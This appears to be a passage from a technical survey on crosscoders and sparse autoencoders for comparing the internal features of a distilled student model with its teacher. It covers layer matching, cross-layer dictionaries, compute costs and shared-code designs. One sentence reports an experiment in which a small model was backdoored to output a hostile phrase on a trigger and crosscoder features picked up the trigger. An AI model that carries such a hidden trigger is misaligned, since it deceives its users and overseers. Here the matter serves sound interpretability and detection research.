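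Csordás and colleagues also say that the two models should be trained independently for the result to be reliable, which excludes distilled pairs. Their concern is that distillation could create the correspondence they were testing for. This concern doesn't apply to choosing layers for a crosscoder, because a correspondence is equally useful whatever caused it. But ordinary distillation matches only outputs, so it may not make the layers correspond any better.

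Their other experiments suggest that small pairing errors matter more at some depths than at others. In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's update is large relative to the residual stream in the first half of the model and drops sharply near the middle. Later layers, except the last few, change the stream little and mostly refine the next-token prediction. A two-layer error would then do little harm at three-quarters depth and more in the first half. The usual choice, a middle layer, is close to the drop. A pair at 44% and 50% depth could in principle fall on either side of it, with one model still gathering information and the other already refining its prediction.

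### Why computation might stretch

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues offer a reason for the stretching in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (October 2026). They trained small transformers on artificial languages produced by a hierarchy of grammatical rules. Two such languages share the upper, abstract rules but differ in the lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation have the same meaning but different words.

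The best way to predict the next token in these languages is known exactly. It works up from the observed tokens to the abstract categories, then down to the token to be predicted, which takes seven steps when there are four levels of rules. The representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar halfway through, when the network is handling the categories that both languages share, and in the trained transformers they were.

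Doshi and colleagues then varied the number of layers. In transformers with at least seven layers, the rise and fall in similarity kept its shape and spread over all the available layers. They note that transformers with too few layers predict less well. A very shallow student might therefore have too few layers to repeat all of its teacher's steps, and some teacher layers would then have no counterpart.

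The experiment supports relative depth only indirectly, because it compares two languages inside each network and doesn't match a shallow network's layers to a deep one's. It also shows that two networks with the same number of layers can be at different stages at the same layer if their training data differed. When the training data had no sentences that mixed the two languages, transformers of the same depth tended to learn a shortcut that packs the whole downward pass into the final layer, and the most similar layer moved from the middle towards the end. Doshi and colleagues expect natural language to require the full procedure, since the shortcut depends on every sentence having the same structure.

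### Where relative depth is a poor guide

The clearest exceptions are pairs of very unequal depth. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers matched almost one to one, while the long middle of the larger model corresponded to only a few layers of the smaller. The late layers were all fairly similar to one another, so the matches there were less distinct. They suggest that every model has to parse its input, which takes a similar number of layers at any size, while smaller models can compress the more abstract work in the middle into fewer layers.

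According to Wolfram and Schein, the first 15 to 20 layers of two models generally correspond one to one. If that held exactly here, layer 15 of Mistral, which has 32 layers, would match layer 15 of Llama, which has 80. Matching by relative depth would instead pair it with layer 37 or 38. An exact one-to-one match is hard to reconcile with their finding that the best matches never stray far from proportional depth, so the best match for this pair of models is probably somewhere between the two predictions. The best match is worth measuring here because the two rules can disagree by more than 20 layers, compared with only a few for models with 28 and 36 layers.

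The diagonal also depends on the text. It appeared on news articles and film reviews but disappeared on random strings of letters, digits and punctuation, where the early and late layers of all models resembled one another and the middle layers didn't. The early and late layers grouped these strings by their last few characters. When one model was given English text and the other its German translation, the diagonal was weak and the middle layers matched best.

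Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following. A distilled student trained on reasoning or chat could differ from its teacher in the same way, and a similarity score computed on web text would not show the difference.

### Does measuring beat the simple rule?

It would be natural to expect the highest-scoring pair to beat a rule that never looks at the activations. One comparison found the reverse. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) tested relative depth against pairing by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. In its common linear form, CKA takes the activations of two layers on the same $N$ inputs, as centred matrices $X$ and $Y$ with $N$ rows each, and computes

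$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if the coordinates of one layer correlate strongly with those of the other.

Pairing layers by relative depth scored 0.917 on the paper's precision measure for models of similar size and 0.918 when going from larger to smaller models. CKA scored 0.457 and 0.561. A rule based on the models' final layers scored 0.915 for models of similar size, but 0.874 from larger to smaller ones. Relative depth therefore did better than that rule mainly when the models differed in size, as they do in distillation.

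The result may reflect the choice of CKA more than measurement in general. CKA reduces all the activations to one number, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. A few directions that persist through many consecutive layers could give those layers nearly the same score, so that noise determines which scores highest. Doshi and colleagues cite evidence that global measures such as CKA show much less agreement between models than measures based on nearest neighbours do. None of these studies has tested whether layer pairs chosen by nearest neighbours give better crosscoders.

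The same paper also learned maps between several layers of one model and several layers of the other. These improved its recall score by 0.09 to 0.12 over the best alternative, which suggests that any single pair of layers misses some of the correspondence. Crosscoders can address this by reading many layers at once, but this takes more compute.

### A worked procedure

Given this evidence, pairing layers by relative depth is a sensible default, and measurement is most useful for checking it. For the 28-layer student and the 36-layer teacher, the procedure could run as follows, counting layers from 1.

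1. Choose the student's layer according to the question. A middle layer such as 14 is reasonable for a general comparison, although Wolfram and Schein found models about equally similar at every depth, so nothing in their data favours the middle. For one particular attribute, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) offers another method. In each model it takes the layer where the features separate texts with and without the attribute most clearly, measured by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It used this to compare a model of 124 million parameters with models of 7 and 8 billion.
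2. Compute the partner by relative depth, here layer 18 of the teacher. Take as candidates all the layers between the same-number partner and the partner counted from the end, which are layers 14 to 22. If distillation included a loss on hidden layers, add the teacher layer that this loss used.
3. Run both models on a sample of the text on which the crosscoder will train, including chat or reasoning text in the same proportions. Centre the activations and remove outliers as for training.
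4. Score the nine candidates by mutual nearest neighbours, with the same number of texts and the same $k$ throughout, because the chance level depends on both.
5. Fit a linear map from the student's layer to each candidate on one part of the sample and measure its error on another part. The student is 2,048 wide, so with 2,048 activations or fewer a linear map could usually fit the first part perfectly and still predict nothing. Tens of thousands of tokens are safer. Divide the squared error by the variance, not by the squared length.
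6. Repeat both scores on several samples of text. Abandon layer 18 only if another candidate beats it on both scores by more than the results vary from sample to sample.
7. If two candidates are still close, train a small crosscoder on each and compare the variance explained in both models at the same number of active features.

*SuperAI* (2026), which combines the abilities of several models in one host model, uses a stricter version of step 5 in which the map must preserve lengths and angles. It scores the map by the average cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations, again on prompts not used for fitting. It also handles more than two models. For each candidate host layer, it finds the best-matching layer of every other model and averages those best scores, then keeps the host layer with the highest average. A crosscoder with several teachers could use the same rule, with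 the student as host.

For a student and teacher, it helps to measure in both directions. The teacher may distinguish texts that the student represents similarly, in which case the teacher's activations would predict the student's better than the reverse. Mutual nearest neighbours can't detect this because the score is symmetric. Doshi and colleagues use a directional alternative called information imbalance, which finds each text's nearest neighbour in one model and checks how closely that neighbour ranks in the other. The result is 0 for identical neighbourhoods and about 1 for unrelated ones.

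If we train crosscoders on several pairs of layers and keep the pair with the most shared features, reporting the result for that pair will overstate how much the student shares with the teacher.

### Why similar layers can still have different features

These scores describe a layer as a whole, while a crosscoder is used to study individual features. For the climbing text, for example, many of the neighbours that Llama and Gemma agreed on ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, as the text itself may have done. Wolfram and Schein suggest that this superficial property could dominate both layers. If so, one shared feature would be enough to produce an overlap of seven in ten, however much the rest of the two dictionaries differed.

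Rare features, by contrast, hardly affect the scores. Suppose a feature in the teacher is active on one token in a thousand, and when active it adds a vector whose squared length is a tenth of the layer's total variance. The feature then accounts for about a ten-thousandth of the variance, so the error of a linear map would barely change even if the student lacked the feature completely.

Two layers can also organise the same information in different ways. Doshi and colleagues found that a network could give translated sentences similar neighbourhoods without representing their shared categories along the same directions, so a linear probe that recognised a category in one language failed in the other. Training on enough mixed-language data aligned the directions. If a student has one direction for a category in both languages and its teacher has a separate direction for each, their neighbourhoods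 could agree well, but no single feature of the teacher would correspond to the student's.

A feature may also appear at different depths in the two models, even when the layers match well overall. A feature that seems to belong only to the teacher at layers 14 and 18 might be present in the student at layer 16. Checking this takes little compute. The crosscoder already gives the feature's strength on every token, so one can train a linear probe on each of the student's 28 layers to predict it. If a nearby layer predicts it well, the student probably has the information, and the supposed difference between the models is at least partly a difference in which layer represents the feature.

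## Crosscoders that read many layers of both models

When a feature appears at different depths in the two models, one remedy is to train the crosscoder on many layers of each, so that it can find the feature wherever each model represents it. The method began with the layers of a single model, and extending it to two models is a small step.

### One dictionary for all the layers of a model

When a feature stays in the residual stream for many layers, separate sparse autoencoders learn it again at every layer. In a hypothetical five-layer example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present throughout, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Five separate dictionaries would contain 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to represent these three.

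A model may also compute a feature across several layers. If it has more layers than a computation has steps, two neighbouring layers can each do part of the same step, almost as if they ran in parallel, so neither layer's update contains the whole feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.

A cross-layer crosscoder handles both cases by giving every layer its own encoder and decoder but only one code. For a model with $L$ layers and activations $h_1, \dots, h_L$ on a token,

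$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = D_\ell z,$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert d_{\ell j} \rVert_2,$$

where $d_{\ell j}$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$ at layer $\ell$. Two layers play the same role here as two models did before, so a feature's directions at layers 5 and 6 needn't agree. This freedom turned out to matter. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong.

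The penalty adds up a feature's decoder lengths over the layers. An alternative is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a feature of length 1 in each of 16 layers, the sum is 16 and the square root is 4. The sum penalises this feature as much as 16 single-layer features, which makes the loss comparable to the total loss of separate autoencoders. The square root favours features that spread over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest it only where features specific to one layer or model don't matter, so it is a poor choice for comparing a student with its teacher.

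### Which layers a feature may read and write

The crosscoder above is acausal, meaning that every feature reads and writes all layers. Several variants restrict this.

| Form | Layers the encoder reads | What the decoder rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All | All layers |
| Local window | $K$ neighbouring layers | The same $K$ layers |
| Weakly causal | One | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | One | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

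An acausal encoder can use activations from layer 20 to decide whether a feature is active at layer 5, although information in the model flows only from earlier layers to later ones. This is a flaw if the aim is to trace how the model computes one feature from another, and causal crosscoders avoid it.

A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the feed-forward networks will add to the residual stream, whereas the other forms reconstruct the stream itself. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, and the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts. A cross-layer transcoder is therefore better suited to studying one model's computation than to comparing two models.

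Causal forms have another disadvantage for comparing models, which only the acausal form avoids. If each feature reads a single layer of each model, someone again has to choose which student layer to pair with which teacher layer, at least in the encoder.

### How it compares with one dictionary per layer

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all layers of the 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one of its features can replace many duplicates across the autoencoders. But each crosscoder feature has an encoder and a decoder direction at each of the 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much computation as training 18 autoencoders with $F$ features each. With the same computation, the autoencoders had a lower loss, and at large budgets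 the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to match them.

The crosscoder did better when measured by the total number of features active anywhere in the model on a token. It reached a given reconstruction error with far fewer of them. This total is the measure that matters to someone who has to read the features.

None of the variants that use less compute removed the trade-off. As the local window widened from one layer to all 18, the loss improved about linearly, and no width gave most of the improvement for a small fraction of the compute. The weakly causal form was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one, but needed three to four times as many features to perform as well.

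Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, report a less favourable result for standard crosscoders. They trained on eight middle layers of four models, with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. On Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder explained 78% of the variance, against 87% for separate autoencoders. In classification tasks such as news topics, the single feature that best separated the classes had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 51 for the crosscoder and 65 for the autoencoders.

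The comparison seems to favour the autoencoders. If each autoencoder could use 64 features on its own layer, together they had up to 512 for the eight layers, while the crosscoder had 64 for all eight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a modified crosscoder with the same limit and the same number of parameters reached 86%. To modify it, Demou and colleagues built the encoder and decoder vectors of all features and layers from a common set of components. During training, they also set each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild that layer.

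### The extension to two models

Suppose the student has $L_S$ layers and the teacher $L_T$. The crosscoder reads them all into one code,

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_S} W_{S\ell}\, h_{S\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L_T} W_{T\ell}\, h_{T\ell} + b\Big),$$

and rebuilds each layer of each model $m$ with a decoder of its own, $\hat h_{m\ell} = D_{m\ell}\, z$. The loss adds up the squared errors over all $L_S + L_T$ layers. Nothing in the equations requires the two models to have equally many layers, and nobody has to pair layers in advance.

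After training, every feature has a depth profile in each model, which is the list of its decoder lengths by layer:

$$p_{mj}(\ell) = \lVert d_{m\ell j} \rVert_2 .$$

A feature's profile might peak at layer 16 of a 28-layer student and layer 18 of a 36-layer teacher. This would show that both models have the feature, and that the student represents it two layers later than relative depth would predict. If a feature belongs only to the teacher, its profile would be close to zero at all 28 student layers, which is much stronger evidence that the student lacks the feature than a short decoder direction at one layer.

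The profiles also show how the two models' layers correspond overall. For each pair of student and teacher layers, one can correlate the decoder lengths across all features, which gives a 28 × 36 matrix. The correlation is high if the two layers tend to use the same features. The matrix is like the ones that support relative depth, but it is computed from features instead of whole activations. It can also show that different kinds of features correspond at different depths, which no single layer pair can represent.

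Lindsey and colleagues tried this design once, on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each feature had 30 decoder lengths, one for each sampled layer. They summarised these profiles by nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates every profile as a weighted sum of a few templates, with no negative weights. With four templates, one covered roughly the early layers of all three models and another the late layers of all three. For the middle layers, the smallest model had its own template and the two larger models shared the fourth.

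They read this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. If they are right, this matters for distillation, because nearly all published crosscoders for pairs of models read a middle layer, where a small student would have the least in common with a large teacher. But the evidence is weak. Asking for four templates forces a division somewhere, and asking for a different number might have moved it. They also gave no reconstruction figures for this crosscoder and didn't examine the features behind the split. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment or tried the design on a student and its own teacher.

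### How far to trust a depth profile

A decoder length at some layer means that the feature helps to rebuild the activation there. It doesn't follow that the crosscoder detected the feature at that layer. Demou and colleagues measured the difference with a score they call coherence,

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell}{\max_\ell s_\ell},$$

which is 1 if a feature depends on one layer only and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. They computed it in two ways. In norm coherence, $s_\ell$ is the decoder length at layer $\ell$. In functional coherence, it is the relative change in the feature's strength when layer $\ell$'s input is set to zero. For the Pythia-410M model, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. By their decoder lengths, the features seemed to span nearly all the layers, yet their strengths depended on about two.

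Some of this gap may be harmless. If a feature persists through eight layers, the encoder can read it only at the layer where it is clearest, even though it is present in the other seven. But functional coherence did vary with the kind of feature. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, features with high scores responded to US states and cities or to verbs of advocacy, while features with a score of 1 responded to digits and closing brackets. Both kinds had decoder lengths spread over most layers.

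The acausal encoder can also make a feature appear to start too early. Suppose a feature is readable only from layer 20 of the teacher, but the tokens it fires on share something already visible at layer 5. The decoder at layer 5 will then learn a direction for what they share, and the profile will appear to start at layer 5. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses weakly causal crosscoders to keep information from later layers out of the code for earlier ones.

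One should therefore check the student's layers with linear probes, as with a single layer pair, before concluding from a profile that the student represents a teacher's feature.

### What it costs

The running example has 28 layers of width 1,536 in the student and 28 of width 3,584 in the teacher. Together they have $28 \times 5{,}120 = 143{,}360$ coordinates. With 32,768 features, the encoders and decoders contain

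$$2 \times 32{,}768 \times 143{,}360 \approx 9.4 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, more than the 7B teacher itself has. A crosscoder for a single layer pair has about 336 million. The table gives the cost of reading fewer layers. Its memory column assumes 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps, all at 32-bit precision.

| Layers read in each model | Coordinates | Parameters | Memory |
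|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 0.34 billion | 5 GB |
| 4 | 20,480 | 1.34 billion | 21 GB |
| 10 | 51,200 | 3.36 billion | 54 GB |
| 28 | 143,360 | 9.40 billion | 150 GB |

The full version doesn't fit on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per number, storing the activations for the 400 million training tokens that Yu and colleagues used would take 115 terabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for one layer pair. Running the two models takes no extra compute, since they compute every layer anyway, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that reading every layer multiplies the network bandwidth needed to move the activations by the number of layers.

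Training takes less computation than one might expect. It needs about six operations per parameter per token, so 9.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens require $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about 12 hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. Real runs are much slower. By the same estimate, the eight-layer dictionaries that Demou and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B should have taken about an hour each, but one run of their modified version took 42 hours.

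The simplest way to save compute is to read only a few layers. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, reading four layers of each at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Each crosscoder covers one model, but the same percentages would suit a pair. They correspond to roughly layers 7, 14, 18 and 24 in a 28-layer student, and layers 9, 18, 23 and 31 in a 36-layer teacher. A four-point profile can distinguish an early feature from a late one, but it can't resolve an offset of two layers. The crosscoder may still detect features that peak between the chosen layers, because most of the features that Lindsey and colleagues plotted peaked at one layer and often faded gradually on either side.

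They also saved training time by starting from autoencoders already trained on single layers. Joining these dictionaries produced many duplicates. To avoid them, they went through the layers from earliest to latest, and for each feature they selected, they excluded the most similar feature in each later layer. They measured similarity as the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. This product is undefined between a student and a teacher of different widths, so one would have to match features by the tokens they fire on.

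A weakly causal design may not save parameters over an acausal one. If each feature read one layer of each model and wrote to that layer and all later ones, it would write to 14.5 layers per model on average, and 32,768 features would need 2.6 billion parameters. But in the 18-layer model, a weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features to match an acausal one. If the same holds here, the total rises to between 8 and 10 billion parameters.

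Another option is to give up independent decoder directions at every layer. For transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues suggest learning one linear map from layer to layer that all features share. In the running example, one decoder per model plus a map to each of the other 27 layers would take about 0.6 billion parameters, instead of the full decoders' 4.7 billion. Demou and colleagues tested a related idea that uses fewer common components. On Pythia-410M, one version of their dictionary had an eighth of the parameters and about 40% more squared error. Their method assumes that all layers have the same width, so a student and a teacher of different widths would need separate sets of directions, though they could share the part that describes the features.

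### Keeping layers and models in balance

The problem of scale is worse when the loss covers many layers. In many models the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues also saw in their 18-layer model. If it grew by 10% per layer, the activations at layer 28 would be 13 times as long as those at layer 1, and their squared errors would count about 170 times as much. The crosscoder would then mostly describe the last few layers. Both Lindsey and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues therefore scale each layer separately.

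Once all layers count equally, a model's weight in the loss is its number of layers. For models with 28 and 36 layers the teacher counts 1.3 times as much as the student, and for 32 and 80 layers 2.5 times. Averaging within each model corrects this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L_S}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_S}\big(1-\mathrm{VE}_{S\ell}\big) + \frac{1}{L_T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_T}\big(1-\mathrm{VE}_{T\ell}\big),$$

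where $\mathrm{VE}_{m\ell}$ is the variance explained at layer $\ell$ of model $m$. Taking equally many layers from each model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, has the same effect and also evens out the number of terms in the encoder's sum.

The sparsity rule also favors features that last for many layers. BatchTopK uses summed decoder length to rank features, and that sum now covers as many as 56 layers, so a feature that lasts for 20 layers will usually outrank an equally strong one that lasts for two. Only about 50 features per token are active to describe both models at every depth, so short-lived features are the most likely to drop out. A crosscoder on a single layer pair could still find them, so it remains useful alongside one that reads many layers.

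### All-layer crosscoders in small models

Crosscoders that read every layer are easy to train on very small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder was acausal and had 1,536 features, with 20 active per token. It reconstructed activations at 17 points before and after the attention and feed-forward steps. Each run took less than three hours on one GPU.

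Its fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The paper measures fidelity by running the model on rebuilt activations and recording how much worse its predictions get. A fidelity of 1 means the predictions get no worse, and 0 means they get as bad as they would if the output of that layer's feed-forward network were deleted.

Other crosscoders for the same model, trained on the residual stream after the embedding and after each of the four layers, show the same trend. They left 13% to 21% of the variance unexplained overall, and the unexplained share was 3.5 to 4.5 times as large in the last layer as in the first. At every layer, the reconstructed activations still recovered more than 80% of the performance lost by deleting the entire residual stream, though this is a gentler standard because that deletion ruins the model. After the model was fine-tuned to repeat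 a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared, 71% of the crosscoder features that changed most responded to the trigger or the phrase.

The decline with depth may arise because early activations depend mostly on the current token, while later ones also carry context and are harder to describe with a few features. It is unknown whether the decline is as steep in models with 28 or 36 layers. If a student and teacher show the same decline, the dictionary would be least complete in their late layers, and any late-layer feature it lacks would have no profile in either model. An average over all layers would hide this, so variance explained needs to be computed separately for each layer of each model.

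## Which model's activations determine the shared code

An ordinary crosscoder computes its code from all the models' activations together, so some of the information it uses to reconstruct the student's activations can come from the teacher. This may be true even if the dictionary explains most of the student's variance at every layer. Other methods compute a separate code from each model and train the codes to be interchangeable, so a researcher can analyze one model at a time.

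### Joint and per-model encoding

Most crosscoders use joint encoding, in which a student $S$ and a teacher $T$ contribute to one code:

$$z = \sigma(W_S h_S + W_T h_T + b).$$

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) averages the two encoder outputs rather than summing them. This makes little difference, because doubling the encoder weights turns the average into the sum.

Per-model encoding computes a code from each model separately,

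$$z_S = \sigma(W_S h_S + b_S), \qquad z_T = \sigma(W_T h_T + b_T),$$

and trains each code to rebuild both models. The student's code must satisfy $D_S z_S \approx h_S$ and also $D_T z_S \approx h_T$. With $M$ models there are $M^2$ reconstructions, and each has its own variance explained.

The designs differ most in how they handle a feature that only the teacher has. Under joint encoding, the teacher's activation turns the feature on and the teacher's decoder uses it. Under per-model encoding, the student's code can't contain the feature, so reconstructing the teacher's activations from that code leaves an error that training can't remove. This error is useful information when comparing the student with the teacher.

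### How the teacher can help to rebuild the student

Suppose a feature fires when the encoder's total for it exceeds 1, and on some token the student's activation contributes 0.1 and the teacher's contributes 1.5. The feature fires, and the student's decoder adds the feature's direction to the student's reconstructed activation. This may well reduce the reconstruction error, although the student's activation alone would not have made the feature fire.

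The student's activations must correlate with a feature, or adding the feature wouldn't help reconstruct them. But the correlation can be too weak to be of much use to the student. Suppose a concept is present on 10% of tokens and the teacher detects it perfectly. In the student, the concept raises the activation along one direction by 1, while unrelated variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 1. A jointly encoded feature for this concept would explain about 8% of the student's variance along that direction. A detector that used only this direction and fired above 1 would catch half of the tokens with the concept, but the concept would be absent about three out of four times it fired.

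The encoder weights don't reveal which model carries the information either. If a linear map $A$ predicts the teacher's activation from the student's, so that $h_T \approx A h_S$, then for any matrix $E$ of the right shape

$$(W_S + EA)\,h_S + (W_T - E)\,h_T \;\approx\; W_S h_S + W_T h_T .$$

Many different pairs of encoders therefore produce almost the same code. Training could produce an encoder that computes a feature mostly from the teacher's activations, even if the student represents that feature just as clearly.

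### Universal sparse autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, used per-model encoding to compare image models. One training step goes as follows.

1. Choose one of the models at random and take a batch of its activations.
2. Encode the batch with that model's encoder, keeping only the $K$ largest strengths on each token.
3. Decode the result with the decoder of every model and add up the errors.
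4. Update the encoder and decoder of the chosen model.

This is a compromise between encoding and decoding all the models at every step, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and training on one random pair at a time, which converges slowly. Each decoder changes only on steps when its own model supplies the code, so most of the pressure towards a common code falls on the encoders.

The three models were DinoV2, which learns from images alone, SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and a ViT that learns to classify images. The widest activation had 768 coordinates, and the dictionary had 6,144 features, eight times as many. Image models have a version of the tokenizer problem because each token stands for a patch of the image, and DinoV2's patches differ in size from those of the other two models. Thasarathan and colleagues interpolated DinoV2's token grid to match the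 others, and they dropped the token that summarises the whole image because SigLIP has none.

The shared dictionary explained 77% of the variance for DinoV2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Separate autoencoders explained about 80% for DinoV2 and 70% for the other two, so sharing lowered the scores by 3 to 11 percentage points. The shared dictionary still performed well on pictures of faces and textures, which were not in the training data, although the ViT's score fell to about 45%.

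Thasarathan and colleagues found positive scores for every pair of models when reconstructing one model from another's code, but these scores were always lower than when reconstructing a model from its own code. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained the method on the same three kinds of model. On average, a model's code explained 61% of that model's variance and 20% of another model's, about a third as much.

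A positive score between models also shows only that the student's activation contains enough information to predict the teacher's features. The student need not represent the concept in the way the teacher does. Training rewards the student's encoder for any feature that helps reconstruct the teacher's activation, so the encoder learns to switch on features that the teacher probably has on a given token.

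### Measuring how universal a concept is

With a separate code for each model, one can count where a feature fires in each of them. Add up the firings of feature $k$ over all $M$ models, and let $q_{ik}$ be the share of them that occurs in model $i$. Thasarathan and colleagues define the firing entropy as

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_i q_{ik}\,\log(1/q_{ik})}{\log M} .$$

It is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all the models and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, near the score of $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$ for a feature that fires equally often in two of the three models and never in the third. Few features scored below 0.2. These included DinoV2 features for converging perspective lines and a SigLIP feature that fired on both star shapes and the printed word.

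However, a feature could fire equally often in each model, and so have a firing entropy of 1, without ever firing on the same patches. The co-fire proportion is a stricter measure, defined as the share of a feature's firings in one model for which it also fires in every other model on the same patch. This proportion exceeded one half for roughly the 100 most important features, but averaged only 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.27 for DinoV2.

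Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features that co-fire more often tend to be more important for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 over all features and 0.89 over those with at least 1,000 co-fires. Part of this correlation comes from how they measure importance. They use a feature's average strength over all patches, including those where it is zero, and both that average and the number of co-fires rise with how often the feature fires.

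### Forcing the codes to agree

If a feature fires in one model but not in another, the models may really differ, or training may have failed to align their encoders. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) removes the second possibility by making all models use the same features. Each model's encoder computes a score for every feature, the method sums these scores across models, and the $k$ features with the largest sums become active in every model. Each model keeps its own activation strengths for those features. A second loss term trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

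The experiments used DINO and the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, with 8,192 features, 64 of them active. The table gives the variance explained for each direction, alongside results for a version in which each encoder chooses its own features and for a re-run of the universal sparse autoencoder.

| Code from → model rebuilt | Features chosen together | Each encoder chooses | Universal autoencoder |
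|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image → itself | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| CLIP text → itself | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| DINO → itself | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| CLIP text → CLIP image | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| DINO → CLIP image | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| CLIP image → CLIP text | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DINO → CLIP text | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| CLIP image → DINO | 0.56 | −0.39 | 0.02 |
| CLIP text → DINO | 0.41 | −4.49 | −0.01 |

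A negative value means the prediction is worse than always predicting the average. Choosing the features jointly gave by far the best transfer between models, but it somewhat reduced how well each of the two CLIP encoders' activations could be reconstructed from its own activations.

The universal autoencoder probably performs better than it did in this re-run, where it explained 11% of the variance in DINO's activations from DINO's own code. Thasarathan and colleagues reported 77% for DinoV2. The inputs differed, since the re-run used one vector per image instead of one per patch. But the gap is so large that the autoencoder seems not to have learned to reconstruct DINO's activations in the re-run. If so, its near-zero scores for reconstructing them from CLIP's code are weak evidence against the method.

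Scores between models also need a control. In another re-run with ten encoders, the universal autoencoder's code computed from DINO's activations on an image explained 79.0% of the variance of the caption's embedding in the text model E5. The code computed from E5's own activations explained 79.4%. An image can hardly determine the wording of its caption that well, so most of the score presumably comes from something that doesn't depend on the input. Repeating the measurement with the code from a mismatched image would show how much.

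SPARC has a different problem as a way to study what one model contains. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured whether a feature means the same thing in two models by comparing the labels of the 50 images that activate it most strongly in each. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 with shared selection, 0.26 without it, and 0.22 for the universal autoencoder. But shared selection largely guarantees a high overlap, because a feature can be active only on the same images in every model. The overlap was still 0.73 after they removed the loss for reconstructing other models' activations, which is meant to align the features' meanings.

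The selection also passes information from one model to another. A list of 64 features out of 8,192 can carry more than 500 bits. When CLIP's code for a caption reconstructs DINO's activation, DINO has already influenced which 64 features the code contains. If the two models were a student and a teacher, the student's code would include information from the teacher, much as in joint encoding.

Zhu and Luo select each model's active features separately and add a loss that penalises disagreement between models. For each pair of codes on the same token, the loss normalises both codes and takes the smaller and larger of the two strengths for each feature. It then sums the smaller strengths, divides by the sum of the larger ones, and pushes this ratio towards 1. A further term reduces the difference in strength on features that both codes use. A fixed random projection maps activations of different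 widths to a common length, so one encoder can serve all the models. A learned gate divides each feature between a shared decoder and a separate decoder for each model.

The common decoder alone explained 54% of the variance on average, and both decoders together explained 60%. Zhu and Luo compared the 54% with the 20% that the universal autoencoder explained between models and the 41% for SPARC, but the 54% comes from decoding each model's own code, while the other two figures come from decoding another model's. A search test gives better evidence that the codes agree. Vectors rebuilt by the common decoder found the same image in another model up to a hundred times as often as chance, though still rarely. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* uses a looser constraint, with training that encourages a concept to have similar energy in images and text. In tests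 with known ground truth, this improved the alignment when concepts did have similar energy in both and did no harm when they didn't.

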